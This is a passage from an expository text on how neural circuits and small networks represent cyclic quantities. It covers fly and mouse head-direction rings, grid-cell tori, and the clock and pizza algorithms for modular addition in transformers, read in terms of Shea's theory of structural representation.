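Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, show that experimenters can disturb one of these contributions without the other. Octopamine is a chemical signal, related to noradrenaline, that neurons called EL neurons release near the active part of the ring. Plitt and colleagues reduced these neurons' ability to make it. The ring still worked, and the bump followed the fly's turns as it did in normal flies. But the assignment was not stable, and the bump drifted relative to a visible landmark almost as if the fly were in the dark.

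Plitt and colleagues also changed which heading each point on the ring went with, while the ring's own geometry stayed the same. They stimulated compass neurons at eight places in turn, each time showing the visual cue at the same chosen angle from the stimulated place. Afterwards, the bump followed the cue at roughly that angle. Silencing the EL neurons during the pairing prevented the change. Stimulating them while showing the cue produced it, even with the compass neurons silenced at the same spot. In untreated flies, most offsets between bump and cue survived six minutes of darkness.

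In a fly that has only ever walked in the dark, the bump settles somewhere and follows the fly's turns, but no landmark has tied any wedge to a direction. It is hard to see what would make the bump's starting position right or wrong. If the fly then turns by 90 degrees and the bump moves by 60, the bump's movement clearly doesn't match the change in heading. So a circuit of this kind can have a standard for how far the bump should move before it has one for the bump's position.

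The offset matters less than it may seem if other parts of the brain shift with it. Flies can hold a steady course at an angle to a landmark, and the usual models store this goal in the same coordinates as the bump. If the heading signal $h$ and the goal signal $g$ both shift by $\delta$, the difference between them, which determines how far the fly has to turn, does not change:

$$(h + \delta) - (g + \delta) = h - g.$$

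*Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) reports that flies returned to the same goal angle after twelve hours without the landmark. This is puzzling because the bump's offset sometimes changes within half an hour in recording experiments. Several days with one landmark may make the offset unusually stable, the goal may shift along with the bump, or flies may use another, undiscovered compass signal.

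If a circuit compares the bump with a stored goal, it uses a relation between two states, and that relation could represent how far the fly has to turn. This would be a structural representation on Shea's strict definition. The bump alone is only a member of an organised family, because the ring holds one heading at a time.

### Heading, or an estimate of heading

In 2019, researchers found a ring in recordings from the thalamus of freely moving mice without using any measurement of where the mice were facing. They plotted the activity of the recorded cells in each tenth of a second as a point, and the points formed a loop. They then fitted a curve to the loop and gave each point an angle based on how far along the curve it lay. The shape of the loop didn't determine which angle was zero or which way round the angles increased, so the researchers chose both by comparing the angles with the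 measured head direction. After that, the angles closely matched the direction of the mouse's head.

Equal distances along the loop also corresponded to equal turns of the head. A circuit that adds up turns requires this, so that the same turning signal produces the same change wherever the bump starts.

Position on the loop accounted for the cells' activity better than the measured head direction did. In one recording, about 6 per cent of the shared variation between cells remained after the researchers allowed for position on the loop, compared with 25 per cent after they allowed for measured direction. This difference could mean that the loop represents the mouse's internal estimate of its heading rather than its actual heading, but it could also come from measurement errors or from activity that reflects a past or future heading.

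Even if the mouse's brain holds a slightly mistaken estimate of its heading, it makes more sense to say that the ring represents the heading itself. The state of the ring is the estimate. If the content were whatever matched the activity most closely, it would always be the estimate, and the ring could never be wrong, because its state always matches itself. Even the bump's drift in darkness would not count as an error. If the content is heading, the ring's errors explain why the match is imperfect.

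Conflicts between cues help to show what kind of heading the bump represents. Basnak and colleagues gave walking flies a bright stripe and a current of air, then moved one of the two by 120 degrees. The bump mostly followed the stripe in some flies and the wind in others. In general, it followed more closely whichever cue it had tracked more accurately when that cue was alone. Some of the flies whose bump mostly followed the stripe turned to face the wind after it moved, so they had detected the change, but their bump had not shifted to match it. Basnak and colleagues interpret this as the compass treating the change as one in the wind's direction, not in the fly's own heading.

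The ring's failure to shift supports the view that it represents the fly's heading in its surroundings, because the wind had moved and a representation of heading should not have shifted. If the ring represented only the bearing of the wind on the fly's body, failing to shift would have been a mistake. The surroundings, though, are whichever landmarks the fly has learned to treat as stable.

### Grid cells and the doughnut

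A grid cell in a rat's brain fires at many places in a room, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The patterns of cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. As the rat moves, different cells become active, and after one full spacing the whole module returns to the same state. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) describes the patch of floor over which this activity repeats as the module's unit cell.

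The activity states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One repeating patch of the floor can be drawn as a rhombus. Its left and right edges produce the same activity, so joining them makes a tube. Its top and bottom edges also match, so joining the ends of the tube makes a torus.

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for a torus in recordings of 66 to 189 grid cells from each of six modules in three rats. They treated each pattern of activity as a point and grew a ball around every point. Holes appear and disappear as the balls merge, and those that last longest show the overall shape. A torus should have one connected piece, two separate circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features when the rats explored an open box.

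The grid cells' activity again formed a torus when the rats ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where individual cells fired in a less regular spatial pattern. Cells also kept nearly the same positions on the torus. A cell's position differed by about 32 degrees on average between the box and the track, compared with 136 degrees when Gardner and colleagues shuffled the cells. They conclude that walls and corners distort the mapping from the room to the torus, while the torus stays the same.

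*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports results from mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. As with the fly's ring, the internal relations were more stable than their alignment with the outside world. The torus stayed the same from one session to the next, but its alignment with a virtual track shifted when the experimenters changed the display's contrast or speed, and sometimes when they changed nothing.

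There is some doubt about how directly the recorded torus reflects the grid pattern. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) analysed real data and a simple model, and found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. Explaining the torus therefore requires the timing of the cells' firing as well as the grid pattern.

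Headings form a circle, as the states of the ring do, but the places on a floor don't form a torus. Each point on the torus corresponds to many places, one in every repeating patch, whereas a structural correspondence as Shea defines it pairs each vehicle with one item. We can keep the definition by taking the item to be the whole set of places, but then the content of one module's state is something like "here, or one spacing further on, or two", which isn't specific enough to guide an animal home.

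### Two modules and one position

Several modules with different spacings can provide it. Imagine a corridor marked in metres, one module whose activity repeats every 3 metres, and another whose activity repeats every 4. Number the states of each module by the distance since its last repeat:

| Position (metres) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
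| Module with spacing 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Module with spacing 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the module with spacing 3 is in state 1, the rat could be at 1, 4, 7 or 10 metres. If the module with spacing 4 is in state 3, it could be at 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is on both lists. No pair of states occurs twice in the table, so the two modules together determine the position over a range of 12 metres, after which everything repeats. With states $a$ and $b$, the position is

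$$x \equiv 4a + 9b \pmod{12}.$$

For states 1 and 3, this gives 4 + 27 = 31, and subtracting 12 twice leaves 7. The range is the smallest distance that is a multiple of both spacings, so spacings of 4 and 6 metres would also give a range of only 12 metres. Some language models similarly encode numbers using several periods.

The longer range makes the combined code more sensitive to noise. If both modules move on by one state, the position correctly goes from 7 to 8 metres. But if noise moves only the module with spacing 3, from state 1 to state 2, the pair now stands for 11 metres, an error of 4 metres. Each module alone is an organised family, in which similar states stand for similar positions within a repeat, but the combined code has this property only for changes that the modules make together.

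There are also pairs of states that no position produces. If the module with spacing 4 is in state 3, the rat must be at 3, 7 or 11 metres, so the other module must be in state 0, 1 or 2. A state of 1.5 would fit none of these positions. A circuit that reads both modules could treat such a pair as a sign of error, or replace it with the nearest pair that fits a position. The response depends on the circuit, so the shape of each module's code cannot determine it.

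### Planning a route with place cells

A place cell in the hippocampus, a region next to the one that contains the grid cells, typically fires when the animal is in one particular part of its surroundings. While a rat is moving, the active place cells therefore correlate with its current location. Shea is more interested in the resting rat, in which the same cells can activate one another in chains that correspond to possible routes.

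Suppose one chain of place cells from the rat's location to some food has five cells and another has nine. If some process compares the chains and selects the shorter one, the rat gets the shorter route. On Shea's account, when one place cell activates another during this planning, the activation represents that the second place is near the first. The relation between the two cells then has its own content, in addition to the content of each cell.

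This content can be wrong even when what each cell represents on its own is right. If two place cells began to activate each other although their places are ten metres apart, each could still fire in the right place as the rat walked about, but the rat would plan a shortcut that doesn't exist. We could explain that mistake only by mentioning the relation between the cells. By contrast, if a fly's bump is 60 degrees off, the bump's position alone explains why the fly goes the wrong way.

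Shea presents this as a plausible reading of the hippocampus, and notes many proposals for how it finds routes, including some in which activity spreads through the whole array in parallel. The argument that nearness is represented holds only if activation between cells contributes to route-finding in whichever proposal is correct.

### Activity in sleep, and whether to call it representation

Head-direction cells stay coordinated in sleep, when the head is still. In 2015 Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues reported in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense* that mouse cells that fired together in waking also fired together in sleep, as though a bump of activity about 60 degrees wide were still there. The ring that researchers described in 2019 had nearly the same shape in REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming, as in waking. The bump wandered along it at random.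 In non-REM sleep the overall level of activity rose and fell, which stretched the ring into a cone, and the bump sometimes moved about eight times faster than in waking.

Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of their six grid modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. They suspect that they recorded too few cells in the module that showed no torus in either stage. These shapes persist without sights or movement, which is strong evidence that connections within the brain maintain them. Their persistence rules out the idea that the cells form a ring only because an awake animal's senses supply a circular input.

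What the activity represents during sleep is less clear. If each point on the ring always stands for the animal's current heading, the activity is wrong almost constantly while a mouse sleeps. On a theory that ties content to function, the points could keep their usual contents in sleep without anything using them to indicate the head's current direction, just as a place cell in a planned route stands for a place without implying that the rat is there. One could also deny that the wandering bump represents anything until someone finds what it does. The recordings are compatible with all three views.

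A sceptic may extend this last reply to waking animals and object that calling the ring a representation adds nothing to the explanation, just as it would add nothing to call a kidney one. Persistence alone is not a good answer, because a revolving door also stays where people leave it, and its angle adds up all the pushes it has received, but it doesn't represent them.

The fly's ring differs from the door in how it interacts with the rest of the brain. Landmarks correct the bump when it drifts, learning adjusts the connections behind this correction, and flies without working compass cells navigate badly. To explain why the correction helps, we have to mention the match between the bump and the fly's heading, which we never have to do for the door. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) adds an example closer to natural behaviour. As flies repeatedly left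 a plume of odour and returned to its edge, the bump stayed aligned with their heading, with the wind as a landmark, and the odour didn't change the bump's height or width. These recordings show that information about heading was available to the flies. To show that they used it on those journeys, someone would have to shift the bump partway through and see whether the fly missed the plume.

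## Modular addition in small networks

The fly's compass adds each turn to a stored heading. Small artificial networks can do modular addition in much the same way, and researchers can read every weight in them and test every possible input. To add two numbers modulo $p$, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12, as on a clock face. Each number runs from 0 to $p-1$, so there are $p^2$ possible inputs.

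### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a single token, so at the start of training nothing marks 5 as coming between 4 and 6. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions. It first memorised these and failed on the rest, and only after about 10,000 passes through the training data did it answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

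The trained network places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

$$(\cos(w_k n),\ \sin(w_k n)), \qquad w_k = 2\pi k/113,$$

so counting from 0 to 113 takes us round the circle $k$ times. A pair of coordinates like this is a Fourier feature. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add $a$ and $b$, it has to get from their two positions to the position of $a+b$. If $a$ lies at angle $\alpha = w_k a$ and $b$ at angle $\beta = w_k b$, then $a+b$ lies at angle $\alpha + \beta$, and two trigonometric identities give its coordinates:

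$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Attention and the neurons after it compute these combinations approximately. For each of the five frequencies $w_k$, the output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer, and add up the scores. Later papers call this method the *clock* algorithm.

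For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At frequency 1, each number lies a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, past the one before it. The angles for 3 and 5 are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, and they add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The angle-addition identities give the same result from the coordinates. The cosine is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and the sine is (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78, which are the coordinates of 1.

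With one frequency, the right answer gets the highest score, but some wrong answers come close. Adding more frequencies widens the gap. The table shows the scores for addition modulo 7, for answers that are 0, 1, 2 or 3 away from the right one in either direction.

| | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
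| Frequency 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Modulo 113, five frequencies out of a possible 56 don't cancel the wrong answers so evenly, but they leave the right one clearly ahead.

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the weights. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns across the 113 answers, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of their size. The activations also show the trigonometric identities. When the team combined the activations in the way that feeds the frequency-14 cosine, the two largest terms were the product of the two inputs' cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of their sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. If the coefficients had been equal and opposite, the two terms would have added up to a multiple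 of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$. Across the ten patterns, the matching function of $a+b$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the corresponding combination of activations.

They also deleted parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything else reduced the network's loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. These deletions show that the network's answers depend on the circles, which a probe could not have shown.

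### The pizza algorithm

The clock method has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Attention helps because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply their vectors. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention, which removes this help by always weighting both numbers equally. The transformers with fixed attention still learned to add and still placed the numbers on circles, but they used a different method.

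It takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, these are the averages for every pair of numbers that adds up to 1:

| Pair | Angles of the two points | Angle of their average | Its distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 205.7°, 205.7° | 205.7° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 0°, 51.4° | 25.7° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 154.3°, 257.1° | 205.7° | 0.62 |
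| 2 and 6 | 102.9°, 308.6° | 25.7° | 0.22 |

All four averages lie on one line through the centre, because 25.7 and 205.7 degrees are opposite directions. Doubling either angle gives 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. Each possible sum has its own line, and the regions nearest to the lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the *pizza* algorithm. The network only has to identify the right line, whichever side of the centre the average is on. This takes an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily produce.

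The neurons still have to double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how. Each neuron has a phase $\phi$, responds to $\cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + \phi)$ when this is positive, and adds a multiple of $\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)$ to the score for each answer $c$. With the neurons' phases spread round the circle, their total approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right)\cos(w_k c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

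Each neuron acts like one of the thin strips added up to estimate the area under a curve. The doubling occurs because the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one.

The distance of the average from the centre scales the whole result, so the pizza's score for an answer is

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This factor makes a pizza circle unreliable for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of it, such as 2 and 6 in the table. On a twelve-hour dial, the points for 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are those for 2 and 8. Both pairs therefore average to the centre, and their sums, 8 and 10, can't be told apart. A clock circle can make mistakes too, but its score has no such factor, so they don't depend on how far apart the two inputs are.

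Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but one circle from the embedding. With one circle, a pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and zero at particular values of $a-b$. The formula with the extra factor explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, against 75 per cent for the clock formula. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4 per cent accuracy and a clock network reached 100 per cent. Adding circles raises the pizza network's accuracy because numbers that are opposite at one frequency can be close at another. Modulo 7, the average of the points for 2 and 6 is 0.22 from the centre at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2.

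Networks can also learn modular addition without arranging the numbers in a circle. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third of those with one layer met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

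### Which numbers are neighbours

The numbers lie around the circle in their usual order only at frequency 1, and in reverse order at frequency $p-1$. At frequency 2 modulo 7, adding 1 moves two sevenths of a turn, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. At frequency 3 the order is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the rule for a prime modulus. If neighbouring points differ by $d$, then $kd$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. This follows from the definition of the circle, since the number $d$ lies $kd/p$ of a turn from 0, and 0's nearest neighbour must lie $1/p$ of a turn away. For the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network, the rule gives these neighbours:

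| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of 0 | 8, 105 | 42, 71 | 11, 102 | 35, 78 | 50, 63 |

None of the five circles has consecutive numbers side by side. At frequency 52, consecutive numbers are 166 degrees apart, almost as far as they can be.

Angles still add at every frequency, because $w_k a + w_k b = w_k(a+b)$. So the relation that every circle preserves is addition modulo $p$. The angles of $a$ and $b$ add up to the angle of $c$, ignoring full turns, exactly when $a + b = c$ modulo $p$. Numerical order has no counterpart on these circles. Closeness on a circle corresponds only to differing by a particular amount, such as 8 or 42, which changes from circle to circle.

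Which differences count as close also depends on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how frequencies emerge in a simple network without attention. Each neuron begins with random weights, which contain a mixture of all the frequencies. The frequencies grow at different rates, and the one that starts with relatively large weights and well-matched incoming and outgoing phases outgrows the rest. A different random start can favour other frequencies, which give 0 different neighbours. The closeness of 0 and 8 on the frequency-14 circle is therefore an accident of training and does not show that the network treats them as similar numbers.

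### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one abstract algorithm. A neuron at frequency 14 is active for a run of numbers that are close together on its circle, such as 97, 105, 0, 8 and 16. A neuron at frequency 41 is active for a different run, which goes up in steps of 11. Both runs can contain the right answer, say 0, but they share few other numbers, so a handful of frequencies is enough to identify it. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which also explains how two grid-cell modules can determine one position. The theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, and 113 is prime, so the network can only approximate this method. In line with this account, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies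 that divide the numbers into exact groups.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more direct comparison. They examined what the neurons receive before the ReLU is applied, taking all the neurons at one frequency together. If a neuron treats its two inputs with the same phase, it receives

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \phi),$$

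which depends only on the sum of the two points, and the possible sums fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two phases are unrelated, the points form a torus in four dimensions. Transformers with ordinary attention, the supposed clocks, turned out to have the disc as well, and so did the clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Its neurons also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, which was meant to be the mark of a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus, and the disc is a flattened projection of it.

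The older distinction between pizza and clock networks still describes a real difference in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on $a-b$, on a scale where 0 means that the score depends only on $a-b$ and values near 1 mean that $a-b$ hardly matters. They found 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks that add modulo 31. Those networks have separate incoming weights for the two numbers, as in the design that formed a torus, so the result fits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' account of where the dependence comes from.

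He et al. studied a network that adds the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, and in which each neuron's output carries the factor $\cos^2(w_k(a-b)/2)$. They proved that, for neurons that square their input, this dependence on $a-b$ leaves false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$ in the total output, even when every frequency is equally represented and the phases are ideally spread. An ideal clock that uses every frequency has no false peaks. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, gets 2.5 in suitable units, the false answers 6 and 3 get 0.75, and the rest get −1. The network still answers correctly because the true peak is higher.

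The neurons' inputs support treating clock and pizza as closely related algorithms, but the scores support treating them as distinct. This disagreement matters less for content than for engineering, because every version works by placing numbers at angles that add.

### How many pairings addition allows

Suppose we find such a circuit with the number labels removed. Addition alone can tell us only part of what they were. Let $f$ be a relabelling that applies to inputs and answers alike. It keeps every sum correct if

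$$f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b) \pmod{113}.$$

Setting $a = b = 0$ gives $f(0) = f(0) + f(0)$, so $f(0) = 0$. If $f(1) = m$, then $f(2) = 2m$, $f(3) = 3m$ and so on, so $m$ determines every other value. Any $m$ from 1 to 112 works, so 112 of the $113!$ possible pairings preserve addition. In the small case with $m = 3$, the sum 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true.

Such a relabelling changes the circles' frequencies. Multiplying every label by 14 turns the frequency-14 circle into a frequency-1 circle, with the numbers in their ordinary order. The other four circles are still out of order, and a different multiplier would put one of them in order instead. So without labels, there is no fact about which circle has frequency 1.

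Seven pairings remained for "$n$ days after" because the meaning of $n$ was fixed and the whole ring could rotate. But here both inputs come from the same set, so rotating the labels makes the sums wrong. For example, shifting every number up by 1 turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 4 + 6 = 2, but the answer should be 3.

Addition still holds if the labels of the inputs all move up by 1 and those of the answers move up by 2. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) points out that a network can allow this if it has separate weights for its input and output tokens. Inputs can then change by $x \mapsto mx + \delta$ and answers by $x \mapsto mx + 2\delta$. For addition modulo 113, this gives 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible relabellings, and even zero can be relabelled.

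One experiment tested whether this freedom affects what a network learns. Each transformer was trained in two artificial languages, each with its own token for every number, and no training question mixed the two. The transformer was then given a question in one language to see whether the highest-scoring token in the other language was the right answer. Guessing would succeed 0.9 per cent of the time.

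| Trained on | Relabellings left | Answers they fix | Zero read correctly | Other answers read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | None | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Addition, with input and output weights tied within each language | 112 | Zero | 85.6% | 1.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | Zero | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| Addition and "which number is larger?" | 1 | All | 27.3% | 12.3% |

After training on addition alone, the network represented answers in the two languages along almost the same small set of directions. When Riemenschneider and Frank removed the eight main directions identified from one language, accuracy in the other fell by 99 percentage points. Yet the average cosine between the two languages' activations for the same answer was only 0.015. Both languages thus depended on a shared structure within one network, but a given point in that structure did not stand for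 the same number in both.

Asking for the larger of two numbers introduces numerical order, which only the original labelling preserves. The average cosine rose to 0.843. Most answers in the last row of the table were still unreadable across languages, so a determinate pairing doesn't guarantee that a network will adopt it.

Within one language, the tokens determine the pairing, because each input token always produces the same point and the point for each answer leads to its output token. If inputs and answers share one labelling, one nonzero anchor is enough, because it fixes $m$. If their labellings can vary separately, two anchors are usually needed.

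### Using angles without representing their relations

The network passes a version of Artiga's test, which weakens the relations between vehicles while keeping each vehicle tied to its item. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, each of the 59 numbers still had its own point, so a circuit that stored an answer for every pair would still have had enough information to distinguish the pairs. But the pizza network failed on pairs of numbers that lay nearly opposite each other, a pattern that is hard to explain without the arrangement of the points on the circle. The drop in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because the later layers had never received such reduced activations.

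Generalisation supports the same conclusion. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only 30 per cent of the questions, so it couldn't have stored the answers to the other 70 per cent one by one. Suppose we swap 3 and 5 on every circle modulo 113, but keep each point linked to its own token and leave the rule of adding angles unchanged. The circuit would then answer 660 of the 12,769 questions wrongly, whereas a list of answers that moved with the points would still answer them all correctly.

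Networks could in principle have placed all 113 numbers at equal distances from one another, so that swapping any two would leave every distance the same. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts the circle with this arrangement, which is a standard prediction for the classes in a classifier and takes $p-1$ dimensions. The arrangement could label the answers correctly, but it would not represent the numbers as angles that the network could add.

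Using the arrangement isn't enough to make it a structural representation in Shea's strict sense. The clock looks like Shea's circuit that adds firing rates, because one rule assigns numbers to angles and two angles produce a third. When members of different organised families interact like this, Shea calls the result a processing structure. The angle between the inputs doesn't have to represent anything. Modulo 7, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 are different distances apart, but the clock treats them alike because they have the same sum.

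The pizza algorithm is sensitive to the angle between its inputs, since that angle scales its scores. But this sensitivity causes the algorithm's errors and contributes nothing to its successes, so it meets only one of Shea's two conditions for structural representation. Subtraction is a better candidate, because the answer to $a - b$ stays the same when both inputs move round the circle by the same amount. A network that subtracts therefore responds to the relation between the two points, and succeeds because it does. So the same circles could be organised families in a network that adds but support a structural representation in one that subtracts.

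### Numbers or elements of a cyclic group

The clock requires its items to form a cyclic group, which means that repeating a single step reaches all of them and combining them works like adding on a loop. Examples include the numbers modulo 113 and rotations by multiples of 1/113 of a turn.

A network can use the same circuit to multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Its embedding seems to use every frequency when analysed with the usual sines and cosines. The analysis becomes simpler if we write each nonzero number as a power of a fixed number, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from exponent 0. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The answer is therefore 3 to the power 1, or 3, which is also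 the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. The network arranges the numbers around its circles in the order of their exponents and adds angles as before, with 1, rather than 0, at angle zero.

The 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113 form a single cycle under multiplication, so a network that multiplies them could use exactly the same circles and rotations as a network that adds modulo 112. The two networks would differ only in which tokens map to which points.

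In a network trained only to add, the tokens are numbers mainly because the researchers call them that, so the labels don't show that the content is numbers. If we multiply every label by 3, the complete addition table stays the same, so the task doesn't determine which token is 1. Nothing in the task depends on 5 being larger than 3 either. A theory that ties content to training history doesn't help, because training would have gone the same way under the new labels.

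Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for group structure directly in networks trained to predict group operations. They found hints that the networks capture commutativity ($a+b = b+a$). Linear classifiers could also reliably identify the members of certain subgroups, although the training data contained no subgroup labels. A classifier shows only that the information is available, but the task does reward this kind of structure.

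A point in a network that only adds is therefore best interpreted as representing an element of a cyclic group, with the tokens determining which element. Calling that element the number 5 implies facts about order and size that the network never uses. There is a stronger case that a network represents numbers if it must also pick the larger of two numbers, and the same may be true of a language model, which processes numbers in prices, dates and scores.

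## The weekday and month circles in language models

Working out which month comes six months after August is a problem in addition modulo 12. Several language models arrange the months in a circle, and researchers have traced the method of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, in some detail. The model probably uses the circle to identify the month the question starts from, but it then adds ordinary numbers. Despite the circle, it doesn't seem to add angles the way small networks trained on modular addition do.

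### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every starting day and every step from one to seven days, and similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2's activations contain both circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would get by guessing, so a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them.

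To test whether the two larger models rely on the circle, the researchers took the activation at the word for the starting day and found the plane in which the days best fit a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point. For a prompt about the day two days after Monday, moving the activation to Thursday's point should make a model that relies on the circle answer "Saturday". They also set the rest of the activation, outside the plane, to its average over all the prompts, in case it also encoded the day.

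In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt, from which they predict the answer.

The researchers fitted this plane using the calendar order, but they also repeated the experiment in Mistral with a plane found by grouping autoencoder directions. At layer 8, moving the day in the autoencoder plane raised the new answer's score above the old one's by an average of 2.01 (odds of about 7 to 1), compared with 2.58 (about 13 to 1) for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the same fitted plane left the two answers about level, while the autoencoder plane still put the new answer 2.32 ahead. The autoencoder plane therefore seems to be a more stable part of the model.

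These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle's plane. They don't show that the models rotate the circle, since a circuit that looked up each day in a list would respond the same way. Engels and colleagues also tested points across the plane, out to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that the angle encodes the day, but a list that assigned each day a wedge of the plane would give the same result.

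The researchers had another reason to suspect that the model used trigonometry. When they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of steps could each explain separately from the last token's activations, what remained in layer 25 of Mistral showed a very clear circle of answers. Before the subtraction, the answers form no obvious circle in the directions along which the activations vary most. The researchers suggested that the model might produce the circle with something like the clock or pizza algorithm. But it could also do the calculation in some other form and put only the result on a circle.

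### Six plus eight, then February

Feucht and colleagues looked for the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to one of the models in those experiments. They asked it about weekdays, months and hours on a 24-hour clock, with steps of up to two full cycles, and gave it ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. It got 97.2 per cent of the ordinary sums right. The table shows its accuracy on the cyclic questions.

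| Questions | Weekdays | Months | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.4% | 65.3% | 70.8% |
| Steps of up to one full cycle | 91.8% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| Answer comes before the end of the cycle | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer comes after the end of the cycle | 64.9% | 55.0% | 60.6% |

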